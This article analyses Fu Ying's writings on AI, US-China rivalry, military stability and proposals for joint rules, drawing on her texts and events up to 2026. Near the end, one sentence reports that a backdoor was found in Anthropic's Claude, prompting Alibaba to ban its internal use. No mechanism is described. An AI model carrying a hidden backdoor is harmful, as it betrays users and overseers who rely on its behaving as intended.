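# Fu Ying's writings on artificial intelligence and international security

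## Fu Ying and her texts on AI

Fu Ying is a former Chinese diplomat who has written and spoken since 2019 about how artificial intelligence (AI) affects relations between states, particularly China and the United States. Her subject is part of international security, the study of how states threaten, deter and reassure one another. AI affects security because armed forces can use it to find targets, plan operations or steer weapons, and because the countries that lead in it gain wealth and influence over the rest. Her small body of work on AI consists of a research paper, some speeches that exist in several versions, and a later essay. In it she asks how AI will change the balance of power and urges the United States and China to agree on rules.

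Fu Ying served as ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and the United Kingdom and as vice minister of foreign affairs, and she chaired the foreign affairs committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. She is the founding chair of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The author's note to her 2025 essay *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility* lists these posts, none of which is technical or military. She draws on long experience when she explains how Beijing interprets an American move or why it words a policy document as it does, but like most of her readers, she relies on specialists to know what a machine-learning system can do or how a weapon behaves in the field.

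### CISS and track-two dialogue

CISS, a think tank, was founded on 7 November 2018, a few months before Fu's first paper on AI. One of its two stated objectives is "offering policy suggestions for decision-making" through research on international order and international relations, so its staff write for Chinese officials as well as for the public. The CISS website is also the main archive of Fu's texts on AI. It often posts them in both Chinese and English, sometimes months after they first appeared elsewhere, so the date on a CISS page is not always the date the text was first published.

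The centre also holds track-two dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts and former officials of different countries, alongside or in place of talks between governments (track one). Fu has led one such series since October 2019 with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Her first American counterpart was John Allen, then president of Brookings and previously the commander of US forces in Afghanistan. Zheng reported in *China-US relations*, a news report in the *South China Morning Post*, that three rounds had taken place by December 2020, all on military systems that use AI. CISS had counted fourteen rounds by August 2026. In May 2026 the Chinese and American presidents agreed to launch a separate track-one dialogue on AI.

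A former official can speak more freely in such talks than a serving one. If a serving vice minister suggests that both armed forces not attack a certain kind of target, the suggestion counts as an offer. The other government can hold Beijing to it, and other Chinese ministries will want to approve the wording first. A former vice minister who makes the same suggestion in a seminar commits nobody. The Americans in the room can answer frankly, and the foreign ministry need never mention the idea if it is poorly received. She can also mildly criticize her own side. In 2019 Fu told a largely foreign audience that China should publish proper translations of its major documents and explain them promptly when foreigners misread them.

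Foreign readers nevertheless see her as close to official thinking, and not only because of her career. She uses the leadership's own formulas. The 2025 essay, for example, opens its account of Chinese policy with the words "Guided by President Xi Jinping's Thought on Diplomacy". State media carry her remarks, and foreigners ask her questions they would otherwise ask the government. When someone at a 2025 summit in Paris asked her why China had no AI safety institute, she explained the choice herself. Her texts are still not statements of policy. A proposal from Fu is fair evidence that people near the Chinese government find the idea respectable, but much weaker evidence that the government would agree to it.

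### The texts in order

Her earliest text on AI is a research paper in Chinese. CISS published it as its first report of 2019, and the *Quarterly Journal of International Politics*, a Chinese scholarly journal, printed it that April. CISS released the English version, *Some Thoughts and Analyses on How AI Will Impact International Relations* (2020), on 20 February 2020 as Issue 1 of its report series. The paper is about how AI affects the international order through the distribution of power among states and the norms they observe. In July 2019, before the English version appeared, the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019), a discussion paper for foreign readers, quoted Fu on AI and international relations.

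On 21 November 2019 she spoke at the New Economy Forum in Beijing, on a panel about the challenge of AI to humanity. The other speakers were Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; the American writer Walter Isaacson chaired. Her remarks exist in three main forms. The fullest is *傅莹在创新经济论坛上关于人工智能的发言* ("Fu Ying's remarks on AI at the New Economy Forum") (Fu, 2020), a bilingual text from her notes that CISS posted in April 2020. *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity* (Fu, 2019) gives nearly the same remarks in smoother English; it appeared on 17 December 2019 on China-US Focus, a website about relations between the two countries. The *South China Morning Post*, an English-language daily in Hong Kong, ran a shorter article, which remains on the CISS site as *Why The US Should Join China in Future-Proofing AI Technology*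 (CISS, 2020).

Two of Fu's appearances in 2020 are known only from other people's accounts. On 15 February she discussed AI with Schmidt at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of politicians, officers and experts. Zhu Rongsheng wrote the account in CISS's *China And US Should Join Hands In AI Governance* (2020), paraphrasing her throughout. Much of the conversation was about jobs, privacy and the difficulty of legislating for a fast-changing technology; it was Allen, as commentator, who discussed the use of AI in war. In December Fu spoke at a forum at Tsinghua, and Zheng quoted a few sentences from a transcript. In one of them she attributed to "experts" the view that the weaponisation of AI is inevitable, rather than asserting it herself. Fu and Allen published a joint essay the same month, *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020).

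Her later texts date from 2025. In February she was in Paris for the AI Action Summit, where she joined a panel on the science of AI safety at a side event of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and lead author of the *International AI Safety Report*, and the American scholar Alondra Nelson were also on the panel. Fu then gave a speech at a closed-door dinner. CISS staff compiled an account of the panel, the speech and her conversations at the summit, in Chinese as *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (CISS, 2025) and in English as *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (CISS, 2025). China-US Focus also carried the English version. The *South China Morning Post* had already published an edited speech under her name, "Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference", which CISS reproduced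 with a Chinese introduction as *人工智能安全合作应超越地缘政治干扰* (Fu, 2025).

The 2025 essay appeared in *Horizons*, the journal of the Center for International Relations and Sustainable Development (CIRSD), a think tank. Much of it reviews *The Age of AI*, the 2021 book by Kissinger, Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, and the rest surveys Chinese policy.

| Date | Text | Outlet and language | Kind of text | Likely reader |
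|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019; English, February 2020 | *Some Thoughts and Analyses on How AI Will Impact International Relations* | *Quarterly Journal of International Politics*, Chinese; CISS, English | Full research paper | Chinese scholars and officials, then foreign specialists |
| 21 November 2019 | New Economy Forum remarks | CISS, Chinese and English | Speech, from her notes | The forum's international audience |
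| 17 December 2019 | *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity* | China-US Focus, English | Edited speech | People who follow US-China relations |
| Probably late 2019 | *Why The US Should Join China in Future-Proofing AI Technology* | *South China Morning Post*, English | Edited and shortened speech | Newspaper readers outside mainland China |
| 15 February 2020 | Munich discussion with Schmidt | CISS, English | Report of what she said | Security specialists |
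| December 2020 | Speech at Tsinghua | Zheng, in English | News report with quotations | Newspaper readers |
| 10 February 2025 | Paris remarks | CISS, Chinese and English | Report of what she said | AI safety researchers and officials |
| 12 February 2025 | *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* | *South China Morning Post*, English | Edited speech | Newspaper readers outside mainland China |
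| Autumn 2025 | *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility* | *Horizons*, English | Full essay | Foreign-policy readers |

### Differences between the versions

Of the texts in the table, only the 2019 paper and the *Horizons* essay are full-length written works. The others began as spoken remarks, which other people then edited, translated or reported. In a few places this changed the meaning.

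The English versions of Fu's November 2019 forum remarks differ from the Chinese text. In the Chinese, Fu says that the legislature's standing committee had approved a draft of the part of the Civil Code that protects personal information. All three English versions omit the word "draft", so a foreign reader would have taken the measure for law, although the National People's Congress did not pass the Civil Code until May 2020. The Chinese text says a government committee issued its principles for AI in June, while the English on the bilingual page says July. Fu's notes attribute to Kissinger a worry that AI might end the age of reason that began with the Enlightenment. On China-US Focus this became a worry about "ending the age of enlightenment", and the newspaper's editors cut the reference to him altogether. The Chinese text is the best guide to what Fu meant, while the newspaper article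 is better evidence of what she put before a wide foreign public.

That article probably dates from late 2019, although CISS posted it on 14 April 2020. In it Fu refers to events "in February" and "in August", and the end note refers to the forum on "November 21", all without a year. An editor in April 2020 would hardly have left the year out.

The accounts of Fu's Paris remarks disagree even on the date. The end note to the newspaper article places the event on 9 February 2025, while CISS says she spoke on the 10th. *Ex-Chinese diplomat* (2025), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also puts her remarks on Monday the 10th, which is the more likely date. A more important difference is in the wording. In both the Chinese and English accounts from CISS, Fu says that China pays close attention to discussion of the risks of AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that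 matches people across most intellectual tasks. In the newspaper she speaks instead of the risks of "generative AI", the ordinary name for systems that produce text and images. The article would therefore mislead a reader who wanted to know whether people near the Chinese government take the more drastic risks of AGI seriously. The Chinese account spells out AGI in characters, so the error was probably introduced when the English was edited. Xinhua's report also has Fu warning of what happens "if countries confront AI on their own", whereas in the other versions she warns about countries using AI against each other.

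In Paris Fu also recalled telling Kissinger in Beijing in 2019 that people could keep AI under control if the United States and China worked together, and that machines would more likely "gain the upper hand" if countries turned AI on one another. This seems to have since become one of her better-known lines, judging by how prominently Xinhua used it, but it is not in her notes for the November 2019 forum. She may have said it in the discussion that followed or on another occasion. The newspaper article connects the exchange with the China Development Forum, a different event, and CISS mentions only a roundtable on AI safety. Until a transcript is found, the line is safest treated as Fu's recollection in 2025 of what she said in 2019.

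### The date of the *Horizons* essay

The essay came out in CIRSD's *Horizons Autumn 2025 / Issue No. 32* (2025), and Fu cannot have finished it much earlier, because she cites a Chinese framework for AI safety from September 2025. Yet long stretches read as though she were writing in mid-2023. She uses the words "More recently" to introduce a White House meeting with technology executives in May 2023. She writes that Europe "is advancing the AI Act", which the European Union adopted in 2024. Her figures on joint research by Chinese and American scientists come from Stanford University's AI Index for 2022, although newer editions existed by the time she published.

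Fu most likely drafted the review of *The Age of AI* in 2023, perhaps in Chinese, and added or updated the survey of Chinese policy two years later. This is an inference from the text, since *Horizons* prints no note about an earlier version. She certainly reused older material, because the essay repeats, with small changes, the passage from her 2019 remarks where she says that neither country can monopolise technological progress.

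The two layers make parts of the essay hard to interpret. Fu complains that "the sitting U.S. administration" restricts China's technology and has shown little willingness to discuss the governance of AI with Beijing. This would refer to Joe Biden's administration if she wrote it in mid-2023, and to Donald Trump's if she wrote it in autumn 2025. A few paragraphs later, in the survey of Chinese policy, she lists dialogue with the United States among China's achievements in the field. The two statements are easier to reconcile if she wrote the complaint before that dialogue took place and left it unchanged.

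## How AI changes power and military stability between states

Fu gave her fullest account of AI and power in the 2019 paper. She returned to the military side of the subject six years later in the *Horizons* essay, through her review of *The Age of AI*.

The account below reconstructs the 2019 paper from a one-sentence abstract from CISS and from passages that the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association quoted or paraphrased. The association's notes give page numbers for most of these passages, which show the order of the argument. Fu limits her subject on page 3, discusses the battlefield on page 8, predicts a race on page 15 and turns to principles for governing AI on page 20.

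### The scope of the 2019 paper

Fu begins by limiting the topic to "the AI technologies and relevant applications that we know of". She means systems built by deep learning, in which a program adjusts a very large number of internal values until its output fits a mass of examples. Such systems need computing power, algorithms and data. She leaves out possible future technologies, which was sensible when writing for scholars of international relations, because nobody can test claims about machines that don't exist yet. In December 2019 she still described super-smart AI as "a far reach for mankind".

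Fu thinks known forms of AI affect the international order in two ways. The first is through what she calls the international configuration, which covers the distribution of power and the relations that follow from it. The second is through norms, which include the laws of war.

The association relayed few of her examples. Two July 2023 articles by Giancarlo Elia Valori, an Italian writer on international affairs, may contain more of them. Modern Diplomacy's *Artificial Intelligence and the New World Order (I)* (2023) has a sentence very close to Fu's statement of the limit on known AI, and Valori (2023), in *AI and the New World Order*, makes the same points about the battlefield in nearly the same words. He does not name her. He may have worked from her paper, or both may have used a common source, so his examples illustrate the argument but cannot be confidently attributed to her.

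Nuclear weapons are the clearest of them, because they changed both the configuration and the norms. Valori writes in Modern Diplomacy that they strengthened the victors of the Second World War, who then set the rules on who may hold nuclear weapons and who may only use nuclear energy. He begins his discussion of AI with its economic effects, citing a 2017 PwC forecast that it would add 15.7 trillion dollars to the world economy by 2030, with 10.7 trillion going to China and North America. He also expects robots to draw factories back to rich countries, so that poorer ones lose the cheap-labour industries through which they might have caught up. That would shift the configuration even if no army used AI.

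### The military argument

Fu's argument about war has three steps:

1. A state's lead in AI will quickly become an overwhelming advantage on the battlefield.
2. The extent and the form of AI's effect on war are still very uncertain.
3. A state that prepares for AI without seeing its military uses as a whole may therefore build "a new Maginot line", at great cost and to no purpose.

France built the Maginot line, a chain of forts along its German border, mostly in the 1930s, with the trench fighting of the First World War in mind. The forts were sound, but the French had prepared for the wrong campaign. In May 1940 the German army went round the strongest part of the line through the Low Countries and the Ardennes forest. In the association's paraphrase, Fu complains that strategists still tend to look at AI's effect on operations from a single perspective. Valori develops the same thought,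 writing that the European powers all had tanks, aircraft and radios by the 1930s, but no one saw what the combination could do until Germany used them together. His modern example is an expensive crewed fighter sent up against a swarm of cheap armed drones.

Taken literally, the first two steps conflict. If the extent of AI's effect is uncertain, nobody can know that a lead will prove overwhelming. Fu may have meant only that a lead *could* prove overwhelming, in some form that nobody can yet predict, which would remove the conflict. In Valori's version, the claim about overwhelming advantage appears in a passage on what "proponents of military AI" expect, and the doubts follow it. The association, however, presents the claim as Fu's own view.

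The weaker version is still enough to worry a defence ministry. Suppose the ministry estimates a probability *p* that a rival's lead will prove decisive, a loss *L* if it does, and a probability *r* that its own programme would prevent that loss. The programme is worth funding if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than its cost *C*. Fu's first step makes *L* very large. Her second step lowers *r*, because a ministry that does not know what form AI will take in war can easily buy the wrong weapons. If *p* is 10% and *L* is 1,000, a programme with a 50% chance of working is worth up to 50, and one with a 10% chance is worth up to 10.

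Waiting raises *r*, since a state can learn what works from other countries' wars. But if a lead quickly turns into an advantage, a state that waits for proof may not have time to act on it. Fu's premises therefore favour spending early on things that will be useful whatever happens, such as engineers, computing power and exercises that combine several systems, while putting off buying large fleets of any one weapon.

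A rival cannot easily tell this caution from an attempt to win. It sees laboratories, chips and trials, and raises its own estimate of *p*. Both states can end up racing even though each meant only to insure itself. In Fu's words, "an algorithm race between AI powers is likely to emerge in the future." The association quotes this sentence and adds that the great powers are unlikely to agree on controls for algorithms the way Washington and Moscow once did for missiles.

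An AI arms race can start even if a lead in AI would not be decisive, because governments only have to fear that it might be. In the Chinese-language article *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations in the Next Decade*, Huang Zhong (2019) argued that AI would not fundamentally change the world's military balance for the time being. He still predicted a new arms race, and thought that AI would make Western states more willing to attack small and medium-sized countries.

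### The six principles and a fast drone

Fu ends the paper by discussing norms. CISS proposed six principles for AI: well-being, security, sharing, peace, rule of law and cooperation. It admitted that they were still vague and abstract, and that experts from several countries would need time to refine them into something everyone could accept.

An example shows how much refining they need. An armed drone is protecting a warship in a busy strait when it detects a small, fast object four seconds from hitting the ship. The officer on duty needs ten seconds to study the picture and decide, so the drone can fire in time only if it fires on its own. Armed forces already have reason to think about such gaps in reaction time. The association describes a simulated air battle in 2016 in which a program called Alpha defeated a human pilot because it could react 250 times faster, and it asks whether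 a commander should switch on a machine for that reason.

Security is a reason to let the drone fire, because the crew may die otherwise, but also a reason to hold fire, because the object might be a speedboat full of tourists or another navy's unarmed patrol drone, and a mistaken shot could start a war. Peace favours restraint in those four seconds, though a navy that cannot defend its ships may invite attack. Well-being applies to both the sailors and the tourists, without ranking them. Sharing and cooperation don't bear on the immediate decision, but they might matter months earlier if two navies agreed on a signal to help their drones recognise each other.

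Of the six principles, the rule of law gives the most guidance. The law of war already requires an attacker to distinguish military from civilian targets and to avoid excessive harm to civilians, so the navy would have to show before launch that the drone can do this in that strait and at that speed. In practice, the officer makes the decision when switching the drone on, so a useful rule would govern that act. Two navies might agree that a drone may fire unsupervised only at uncrewed objects, within two kilometres of its ship, and for thirty minutes after a named officer activates it. All six principles permit such a rule, but they also permit much looser ones.

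Later Chinese statements have not closed this gap. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, the Chinese government asked states, especially major powers, to be prudent and responsible in developing and using military AI. Xinhua (2025) reported a widely held view at the World Peace Forum in Beijing that humans should always make life-and-death decisions. In March 2026 the Chinese defence ministry likewise objected to letting algorithms decide who lives or dies. Under a strict reading, this principle would ban the drone from firing on its own at anything with people aboard. A looser reading would allow it because a human switched the drone on, so one government could let its drones fire on their own while another that had signed the same statement prohibited it.

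The dispute is also about what kind of rule to have. In a CISS report on global governance of AI security, Zhu Rongsheng and Su Shi (2023) describe one camp that wants a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons outright and another that prefers "good practices" for developing and using them. The most usable idea in Fu's own texts is a ban on using AI-enabled weapons against sites such as nuclear power plants and large dams, which she mentions in the *Horizons* essay and which came from the joint project with Brookings. Programmers can load a list of forbidden places into a drone before it takes off, so the rule holds however fast the drone selects targets. The ban would not protect targets outside those places, such as a speedboat.

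### Dangers in the *Horizons* essay

In the 2025 essay, Fu takes most of the military dangers she describes from *The Age of AI*. She introduces a "core concern" of Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, then continues for several sentences without repeating the attribution, so a hurried reader could mistake their claims for hers.

| Danger | How it would arise | Whose claim |
|---|---|---|
| Limits that nobody can check | Programs leave no trace of manufacture and run on any networked computer | The three authors', reported by Fu |
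| Opaque decisions | AI reaches conclusions without showing its reasoning, possibly at the level of national strategy | The three authors', reported by Fu |
| Misread intentions and escalation | AI raises military capability beyond what people can follow, so rivals find each other harder to predict | The three authors', reported by Fu |
| Greater and more accessible destructive power | States combine AI with cyber or nuclear weapons | The three authors', reported by Fu |
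| Decisions without moral reflection | AI follows rules and optimises, and cannot recoil from suffering | In Fu's own voice, but close to the book |
| Technology turned against the other side | Relations between China and the United States worsen | Fu's own, from her 2019 remarks |

Fu probably accepts the four dangers she reports from the book, since she disputes none of them. She criticizes the book only for relying on Western thought and history and for offering few concrete solutions. But she adds no evidence for the dangers, so citing her in support of them amounts to citing the book again. She reports that the book found no clear evidence of an active race in AI weapons, though she had predicted one in 2019.

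Limits on software are harder to verify than limits on missiles. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and inspectors can count launchers and check the total against a treaty. A treaty on AI-enabled weapons might instead require every armed drone to wait for human approval before it fires. The same hardware can run software with or without the approval requirement, so an inspector would have to read the code to tell which is installed. The owner will want to keep that code secret because it would show an enemy how to fool the drone. Even if the owner shares it, they can install a different version the day after an inspection.

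The book's claim that people can develop AI programs on any networked computer is too strong for the largest systems. Developers train the leading models of 2026 in huge data centres full of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. Of the three elements in Fu's 2019 definition, computing power is the one inspectors could most plausibly count, since anyone can copy an algorithm or a set of data. Limits on computing power might therefore slow work on new frontier models, but they would have little effect on a finished program small enough to run inside a drone.

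Opacity leads to misreading, which leads to escalation. Zhu and Su mention a collision on 14 March 2023 in which a Russian Su-27 fighter damaged an American MQ-9 drone, which then crashed into the Black Sea. A pilot was flying the fighter and a crew on the ground was controlling the drone, so each government could ask its own people what had happened. If software had been steering both aircraft, the two governments might not have known at once whether their aircraft had followed an instruction or made an error, and each would have had less reason to believe the other's explanation. If both sides had automatic systems set to respond to an attack, those systems could have responded before either government had finished asking what happened.

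### Known AI in 2026

Fu limited her 2019 paper to AI built by deep learning from computing power, algorithms and data, and left out future capabilities. Developers still build AI this way in 2026, but its abilities have moved a long way towards what people in 2019 treated as a matter for the future. The association's 2019 paper, written for the same debate, contrasted weak AI, which recognises speech or images, with strong AI, which can make plans, solve problems and understand complex ideas. Leading models now do a good deal of what the paper listed for strong AI, though the association also required strong AI to have a consciousness of its own, which nobody has shown in any system.

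The limit therefore made the paper outdated sooner than she could have expected. In August 2026 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs referred to reports that some AI models could attack critical infrastructure. A program that can shut down a power grid lets its user hurt a much stronger state without a battlefield advantage, and the victim may not know whom to blame. In an article urging China and the United States to work together on AI safety, CISS deputy director Xiao Qian (2026) wrote that accidents involving frontier systems were increasing and that laboratory heads in both countries were preparing for AGI. Fu was speaking about AGI risks by 2025.

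Private companies also complicate her first premise. Jang (2026), in *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, describes how Anthropic refused to let the US government use its language model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The government then told the relevant agencies to phase out the company's products. The United States had the technology, but its armed forces could not use it on their own terms. A national lead in AI may not turn into a military advantage as "quickly" as she suggests when the lead belongs to companies that restrict how their technology is used.

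Recent wars do not show whether such a lead is overwhelming. In a question to the defence ministry in March 2026, a journalist cited reports that US forces had used AI tools heavily in operations against Venezuela and Iran. Both cases fit Huang's forecast about attacks on weaker countries. But the United States was far stronger than either opponent before it used any AI, so these operations cannot show how much the AI contributed, or what would happen between two powers that both have it.

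### Research on military stability

Military stability means that rivals have little reason to strike first, escalate a crisis or race for new weapons. Fu's account suggests that AI weakens it. Chinese scholars have since disagreed about this, mainly over nuclear weapons.

Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), in the Chinese-language article *The Influence of AI Technology on the Form of War and Its Strategic Significance*, argue that AI helps preserve the balance between great powers. In their view, AI makes individual units more capable and uncrewed ones cheaper, speeds up the cycle of observing, judging, deciding and acting, and lets forces fight as loose networks without a single centre, which makes them harder to destroy. They conclude that great powers become better at deterring conventional attack, while nuclear deterrence works as before. If they are right, Fu's first premise fails between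 equals, because neither side gains much by striking first when both have networks that can survive the attack.

Ding and Jiang (2025), in *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, reach the opposite conclusion, largely because they do not think AI will stay out of nuclear forces. They accuse Washington of letting it spread from conventional weapons into the nuclear field, and argue that this makes a pre-emptive nuclear strike and escalation more likely in a crisis. For example, AI might help one side find the other's hidden missiles, which would give the other side a reason to fire them before losing them. In the longer term, they expect an arms race, weaker control over the technology and less openness about weapons. These dangers are close to those Fu reports from *The Age of AI*, but Ding and Jiang explain more specifically how AI could lead to nuclear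 war.

Ding and Jiang's advice has the same problem as Fu's argument. They want China to build up its own AI-enabled forces while promoting international rules for them. They blame instability on American military AI alone, but an American planner could apply the same reasoning to the Chinese build-up they recommend. Jia and Wang are more hopeful, but their view depends on AI not changing nuclear deterrence, and the evidence needed to check that is mostly secret. From what is known now, the pessimists have the better case for nuclear forces, where a single error could be catastrophic, but the question is open for conventional forces.

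Other scholars doubt that a single description fits the whole relationship. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that AI intensifies competition between great powers but also ties them together through shared supply chains, common risks and a technical community that works across borders. Qi Haotian (2025), in the Chinese-language article *Beyond Dualism*, classifies relations over AI by how high the risk is and how easily people can identify it. Two states may therefore race in one field, keep cautiously apart in another, and regulate or develop the technology together in others. He adds that states that judge the same risk differently will also differ in how willing they are to cooperate. This fits the problem of race or insurance, in which one state's ministry sees laboratories as insurance and a rival sees the same laboratories as part of a race.

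Scholars at Fu's centre have been cautious about how soon rules might follow. Zhu Rongsheng, Feng Ziwen and colleagues (2023), in *International Security Challenges and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed proposals to borrow from earlier arms control, ban lethal autonomous weapons altogether and regulate how the technology develops. They concluded that none would prevail in the short term because too many different actors were shaping the norms at once. Yang, in *'Machine warfare is coming'*, reported a similar warning from a later lecture at Tsinghua by Robin Geiss, who directs the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. Geiss thinks a major global convention is unlikely in the short term and wants governments and industry to turn to practical dialogue.

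## Why the United States and China should agree rules

Fu makes her main case for joint rules in the November 2019 speech. In the China-US Focus version she never mentions weapons or armed forces, although she asks whether the two countries will use technology to hurt each other. Her case has five premises:

1. The United States leads in AI innovation and China comes second, so both carry more responsibility than other countries for what happens next.
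2. Neither country can monopolise technological progress.
3. Their strengths are complementary. American companies lead in technology, especially semiconductors, and American universities are ahead of all others. China has the most users, which lets developers improve their algorithms faster.
4. Researchers in the two countries already work together. Fu cites a count by Clarivate Analytics, a company that indexes scientific papers, of 4,000 jointly written AI papers from 2013 to 2017.
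5. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted restraint only after crises that threatened everyone.

Fu concludes that the United States and China must first decide whether to face AI together or as enemies, and that they should not need a bigger crisis to force that decision.

There are two arguments for agreeing rules. The first is that countries with matching strengths and shared research will get more out of AI by cooperating. The second is that rivals who hold a dangerous technology need rules because they are rivals. Trade and research ties have weakened since 2019, which damages the first argument but not the second.

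### Responsibility and monopoly

A code of conduct for AI would achieve little if the two largest developers ignored it, so Fu has good reason to start with them. But the leading country also has the most to lose from rules. In September 2026, just after agreeing with Xi Jinping to set up an alert system for AI incidents, Donald Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At their next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

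Fu answers that nobody can keep such a lead. Events have mostly supported her. According to Xiao, the CISS deputy director, people in Silicon Valley were shocked in 2026 by how close Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, had come to the best American systems.

A government can still want a lead without expecting a monopoly. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Fu's 2019 claim about an overwhelming battlefield advantage supports him, because if she is right, even a lead of a few months could matter a great deal. She calls zero-sum competition self-defeating in the speech, but never reconciles this with her 2019 claim.

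Other countries may also object to rules written by the United States and China alone. In *Shared safety responsibility*, Cai (2026) warned against turning AI governance into a closed club of a few technological powers. The Chinese foreign ministry has taken a similar position. When asked in September whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI globally, its spokesperson said the United Nations should be the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Fu wants the two powers to work "with the rest of humanity", but does not explain what part the rest would play.

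### Complementary strengths and shared research

Complementarity was the most commercial of Fu's premises, and later events have undermined it the most. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has tightened the limits several times. By November 2026 the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence was the H200, which AsiaOne described as Nvidia's second tier. Bessent said that Chinese customers were ordering few of them because China was trying to build its own.

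Fu anticipated this in 2019, when she warned that if the United States forced decoupling, China would find other partners or develop its own solutions, and American companies would lose influence. The warning was sound, but as it comes true, each country needs the other less. The process is far from complete. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind.

In the 2019 version of Fu's argument, China mainly contributed users, but by 2025 she was presenting it as an industrial power in its own right. She said in Paris that American technology giants led in the "virtual world" of cutting-edge AI, with enormous capital behind them, while China led in the "real world" of applications, thanks to its manufacturing and its vast market. She expects combining these strengths to be the best path to safe AI, "if history is a guide", but gives no historical example.

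Cai's figures, from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, fit this picture fairly well. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese ones 35, while China ranked first in AI papers, citations and granted patents. But countries can have different strengths without needing each other, and Cai does not infer that these two do. Cai expects the United States to keep control of key technologies whatever China can offer.

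The figure for joint papers is also weaker evidence than it seems. Fu cites 4,000 papers in five years but gives no total to compare them with, and her count ends before the worst of the trade dispute. In the *Horizons* essay she cites newer data showing that American and Chinese researchers wrote more AI papers together between 2010 and 2021 than researchers from any other two countries, but that data ends a year before the chip controls. Xiao writes that researchers have since had fewer and fewer opportunities for direct contact, and wants them to be able to meet without fearing that it will restrict their future travel.

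An American sceptic could accept every number and still object that each joint paper helps a rival learn. Fu would reply that AI research has always advanced through people building on each other's ideas, so ending collaboration slows both countries. That is a fair answer for published science, but it doesn't cover chip designs or the inner workings of commercial models, which companies can keep secret.

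### The Cold War precedent

Fu discusses the Cold War in one sentence of the speech and names no crisis. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 fits her description best. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline the following June and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests in August 1963. They first agreed limits on long-range missiles in 1972.

The United States and the Soviet Union did not always need a scare before they agreed rules. In December 1959 both signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases and weapons tests on the continent and lets each party inspect the others' stations. Neither had much to give up there. This supports Fu's case, because it suggests that rules are easiest to agree before a weapon becomes important to its owners. The example is less encouraging for AI in 2026, when the American and Chinese armed forces both have plenty to give up.

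In the *Horizons* essay, Fu gives a different history. She credits arms control and verification to long negotiations and years of scholarly debate, including Kissinger's contributions. She still describes the fear of annihilation, but she no longer says that crises brought the two sides to an agreement. This version probably appeals to her because she runs a dialogue between scholars.

Neither history supports her view that the two countries must first decide whether they are partners or enemies. Washington and Moscow were enemies both when they installed the hotline and when they limited their missiles. They traded little and did little research together, and they made agreements because each feared the other's weapons. Cai calls acknowledging competition "the necessary starting point" for serious cooperation. Xiao also wants practical cooperation alongside competition. Neither mentions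 Fu, but both would have the countries cooperate without first making the decision she requires.

Kissinger's thinking in 2019 was closer to Fu's. In *Horizons*, she recalls him saying that the fundamental challenge was whether the two countries were entering a truly adversarial relationship, and that if they diverged they would compete across the world and divide it. In *The Age of AI*, he and his co-authors asked for less. They thought absolute trust between nations was impossible and wanted talks that would at least give the two governments a shared strategic vocabulary and a better idea of each other's red lines.

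### A harder tone in 2025

Fu repeated much of this argument in 2025. She still held that the two leading countries had a special responsibility, that neither could monopolise progress and that both would suffer if they stopped working together. She even reused her 2019 sentence about what a breakdown would harm, changing only "general progress" to humanity in *Horizons*.

Her view of Washington hardened much more. In the speech, she said that "some people in Washington" wanted decoupling but that the two countries could still avoid it. When someone in Paris asked her how the two countries could cooperate on AI, she replied that few people saw much promise in it. According to CISS, she blamed consistent American efforts to block China's technological progress for "poisoning the atmosphere". She also called geopolitical interference a third level of concern about AI safety, alongside the risks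 from the technology's applications and from its development.

She illustrated this with an imaginary graph on which technological innovation rises steeply, relations between China and the United States fall, and the two lines cross. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, Fu (2025) added that the crossing "should never have happened". Innovation and diplomatic relations have no common unit, so the point where the lines cross has no meaning. The graph still conveys her worry that the need for cooperation is growing while the means for it shrink.

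In *Horizons*, Fu complains about the US administration and presents American policy as the main obstacle to cooperation. She adds that Kissinger's appeals for cooperation do not reflect the US government's actual position. Her complaint is common in China. In the Chinese-language editorial *China-US AI Dialogue and Cooperation Help Manage Risks*, China Daily (2026) likewise accused Washington of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports.

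Xiao works at Fu's centre but blames the two countries more evenly. She finds the same contradiction in American policy, but writes that Beijing had yet to state a clear public agenda for the renewed talks, which let the United States shape much of the discussion. She also describes restrictions on both sides. Washington limited imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots. Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, banned internal use of Anthropic's Claude after China's national vulnerability database reported a backdoor in it.

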